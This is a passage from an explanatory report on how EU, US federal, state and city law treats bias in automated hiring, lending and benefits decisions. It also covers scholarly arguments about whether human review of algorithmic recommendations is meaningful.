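- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
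- Its records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not have been enough.

The extension to deployers matters because a provider can test its software but can't see what reviewers do with its recommendations. The amendment's preamble states that a deployer's actions can also cause bias. Article 4a specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence later inputs, as when a company trains a new model on old decisions.

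Some of the conditions make good monitoring difficult. The ban on access by other parties makes it risky to let an outside body hold the data. A contractor that works only on the company's instructions may not count as another party, but the article doesn't specify this. Early deletion is also awkward for an employer that has to combine several years of applications or wants to check later whether the bias has returned.

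Article 4a also states that it creates no obligation for the organisations it adds. An employer may use ethnic data to check its reviewers for bias, but the article does not require it to. Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias once the postponed deadlines arrive.

### Two American rules that pull apart

US disparate-treatment law discourages employers from using a protected attribute, while disparate-impact law requires them to know how their practices affect each group. An employer can calculate a selection-rate ratio, but it runs into difficulty when it tries to act on the result.

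In 1991 Congress forbade employers to adjust the scores of employment tests, or to use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer whose software selects women at 0.65 times the rate of men therefore can't lower the cut-off for women, even where this would be the most accurate way to narrow the gap. It can replace a biased label or drop a feature that has nothing to do with the job. Lawyers disagree about whether the law allows methods that use a protected attribute during training but not afterwards.

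Discarding the results can also be unlawful. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because they would have left no Black candidate eligible for immediate promotion. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of the candidates who had done well. To justify it, the city would have needed a strong basis in evidence for believing that using the results would make it liable for disparate impact. Employers are therefore safer finding a problem while they design a selection process than after candidates have their scores.

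The Office of Legal Counsel objects to disparate-impact liability because of this conflict. Huang and Hooker also cite research suggesting that companies invest less in accurate models when they expect that they will have to equalise results between groups. But without disparate-impact law, a company could keep a rule unrelated to the job that excludes far more Black applicants, unless someone could show that the company intended to exclude them. An applicant who sees only their own rejection will rarely have evidence of intent.

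### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. That September the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, which include many hospitals and public agencies. The Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion and the EEOC's reported vote to rescind the four-fifths rule continued this policy.

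None of these steps changes Title VII, the employment statute, which Congress amended in 1991 to include disparate impact. Applicants can still sue employers, and many states have their own laws. But when an applicant believes that software produces a disparity, a federal investigator is now less likely to obtain the records needed to prove it.

The law on disparate-impact claims against lenders depends on the kind of loan. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't mention disparate impact, but regulators accepted such claims under it for decades. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to state in Regulation B, which implements the Act, that the Act doesn't allow them. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so the Bureau's view wouldn't settle the question. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court recognised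 disparate-impact claims under that act in 2015.

Personal loans have no such second statute. The platform that charged women more than their risk justified was not allowed to ask for their gender, except for a voluntary self-test under Regulation B. If a lender also faces no claim over unequal effects, it has little legal reason to run such a test.

Huang and Hooker report that Colorado and New York, by contrast, require insurers to show that their pricing doesn't discriminate. They warn against accepting an ordinary significance test as proof, because it can miss a real gap when the sample is small. Their procedure requires the company to show that any gap is below a fixed tolerance, and it can return pass, fail or insufficient information. When they tried it on the Illinois car insurers, all 34 failed a test of equal prices for equal risk. Drivers in minority postal areas paid \$34 to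 \$158 more per year than drivers in comparable white areas.

### Suing the supplier: Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used recruitment software from Workday, and all of them rejected him. He sued Workday rather than the employers. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied, so probably no person read the application.

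Workday argued that it only supplied tools and that its customers made the hiring decisions, much as SCHUFA had said of its scores. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims go ahead, on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent if they had delegated the rejection of applicants to it. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim.

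These rulings concern who can be sued and who can join the lawsuit, not whether the software discriminated. They matter for human review because a supplier's liability as an agent depends on what employers delegated to it. Workday's defence would benefit if recruiters read every application, but not much if they saw only the applicants the software recommends.

### Audits in New York City and duties in Colorado

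New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the previous year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor calculates selection-rate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool. The audit covers the tool rather than the final decisions, so it would miss any bias that reviewers add.

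The law covers software that replaces or "substantially assists" a human decision. The city's rules define this narrowly, so the law applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including human judgement. An employer that says its recruiters give the score and the CV equal weight can conclude that the law doesn't apply.

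Compliance appears to be low. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered and doesn't have to disclose that decision. In December 2025 the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

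Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was broader, covering software that was a "substantial factor" in important decisions about employment, lending, health care and similar matters, meaning that it assists in the decision and can alter the outcome. Companies would have to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and, where technically feasible, offer human review on appeal. The legislature postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026, and the Act has remained contested, so the 2024 wording is more useful as an example of drafting than as a guide to companies' current duties.

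### Whether a nominal reviewer is enough

The incentive to add a nominal reviewer depends on how a law defines its scope. California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which companies must follow from January 2027, show how a law can reduce that incentive. The rules cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To fall outside them, a company needs a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

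| Law | What brings a system under it | Effect of adding a nominal reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision based solely on automated processing | An escape on a literal reading, but SCHUFA and the 2018 guidance make it unreliable |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | A listed use, such as hiring or credit scoring | Practically none for software that scores people |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Output that outweighs every other factor or overrules them | A likely escape, because the employer judges the weight itself |
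| Colorado's 2024 text | Software that assists and can alter the outcome | Little |
| California's privacy rules | Software that substantially replaces human decision-making | None, unless the reviewer meets the three conditions |
| Title VII | Any employment practice with an unlawful effect | None |

The AI Act exempts some listed uses that don't materially influence a decision, such as when the software only does preparatory work. But it never exempts software that profiles people, for example by scoring applicants or borrowers on their personal characteristics.

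Broad scope also has a drawback. If a law applies in the same way whether the reviewer is excellent or useless, a company can't reduce its legal obligations by paying for an excellent one. California's approach rewards good review, but someone has to check that it happens, because a company can write authority into a reviewer's job description even if no reviewer ever uses it.

### The argument against relying on oversight

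Ben Green, who also co-wrote the bail experiment, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that staff keep discretion to override it, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them rely on people to spot a model's mistakes and correct them without adding their own, which the evidence suggests people can't do reliably.

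Green argues that requiring oversight that doesn't work can be worse than requiring none, because it makes a flawed tool seem acceptable. Suppose a benefits agency wants to buy software that wrongly flags one group more often than others. If a person reviews the flags, the agency can say that a person makes the final decision instead of having to defend the software's error rate, and the purchase goes ahead. When the errors come to light, the supplier can say that its product only gave advice, and the agency can blame its staff for not noticing.

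Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for that decision at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then examine this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The benefits agency might get suitable evidence from a trial in which staff decide some cases alone and others with the software, while the agency records what the software would have decided by itself. The agency could then compare errors and gaps between groups under all three methods. The child protection trial in Colorado came close to this design but included too few Black children for firm conclusions about them. A small agency might never gather enough cases. While it tried to gather them, its staff would go on deciding without software, and the evidence on unaided recruiters and judges gives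 no reason to assume that they would be fair.

The Colorado results also make Green's claim about people's abilities look too general, since the social workers there seem to have improved on the software. But the results support the proposal more than they weaken it, because if oversight works in some settings and fails in others, an agency should find out whether it works in its own.

### What individual review can still do

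Green's test concerns how well oversight works across many cases, but individual review has purposes that such a test doesn't measure. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price note that lawmakers put people into automated systems for many purposes, including correcting errors, giving reasons for decisions, slowing a process down, and treating the affected person with respect. The scholars criticise laws that require a human without specifying the human's role, since a reviewer who suits one role may be useless in another.

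The argument from dignity is that someone who loses an income or a child deserves to have another person consider their circumstances, even if that person reaches the same answer as the software. The argument is weaker when the reviewer spends a few seconds on the case, because the person affected then gets only the appearance of attention.

More practically, contestability lets a reviewer correct mistakes in individual cases. Suppose a benefits agency's software confuses a claimant with another person of the same name who has a second income. A reviewer who can look at an identity document will correct this in minutes. Comparing groups would not reveal the mistake, and fixing the model would come too late for the claimant. Like the Colorado teams, this reviewer has a fact that the software lacked.

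To correct errors like this, people need to be able to request a review by someone who has time and access to new evidence, but a person doesn't need to approve every recommendation. A right to request review can't replace monitoring, because people who don't know that software has treated their group worse have no reason to appeal. An agency could accept Green's proposal for deciding whether to use the software and still guarantee an individual hearing to anyone who wants one.

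### Who gets the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if the operator had little control. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots misunderstood what the aircraft was doing. Accounts of the crash emphasised pilot error, although automation had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

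A reviewer can easily end up in the same position. A recruiter with four minutes per vacancy and no information about the software's errors can't realistically find a bias that appears only in the totals, yet the recruiter's name is on every rejection. The Polish clerks feared trouble if they overrode a profile, but they could also have faced blame for accepting a bad one.

Legal liability mostly falls on parties other than the reviewer. US courts generally hold that Title VII makes the employer liable rather than individual employees, and Mobley's case may extend liability to suppliers. The reviewer risks discipline, dismissal or public criticism. The AI Act offers reviewers some protection, because from December 2027 a deployer that gave them no training, authority or support will itself be in breach. To use that protection, reviewers will need records of the recommendation they saw, the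 information that came with it and the time they had to decide.
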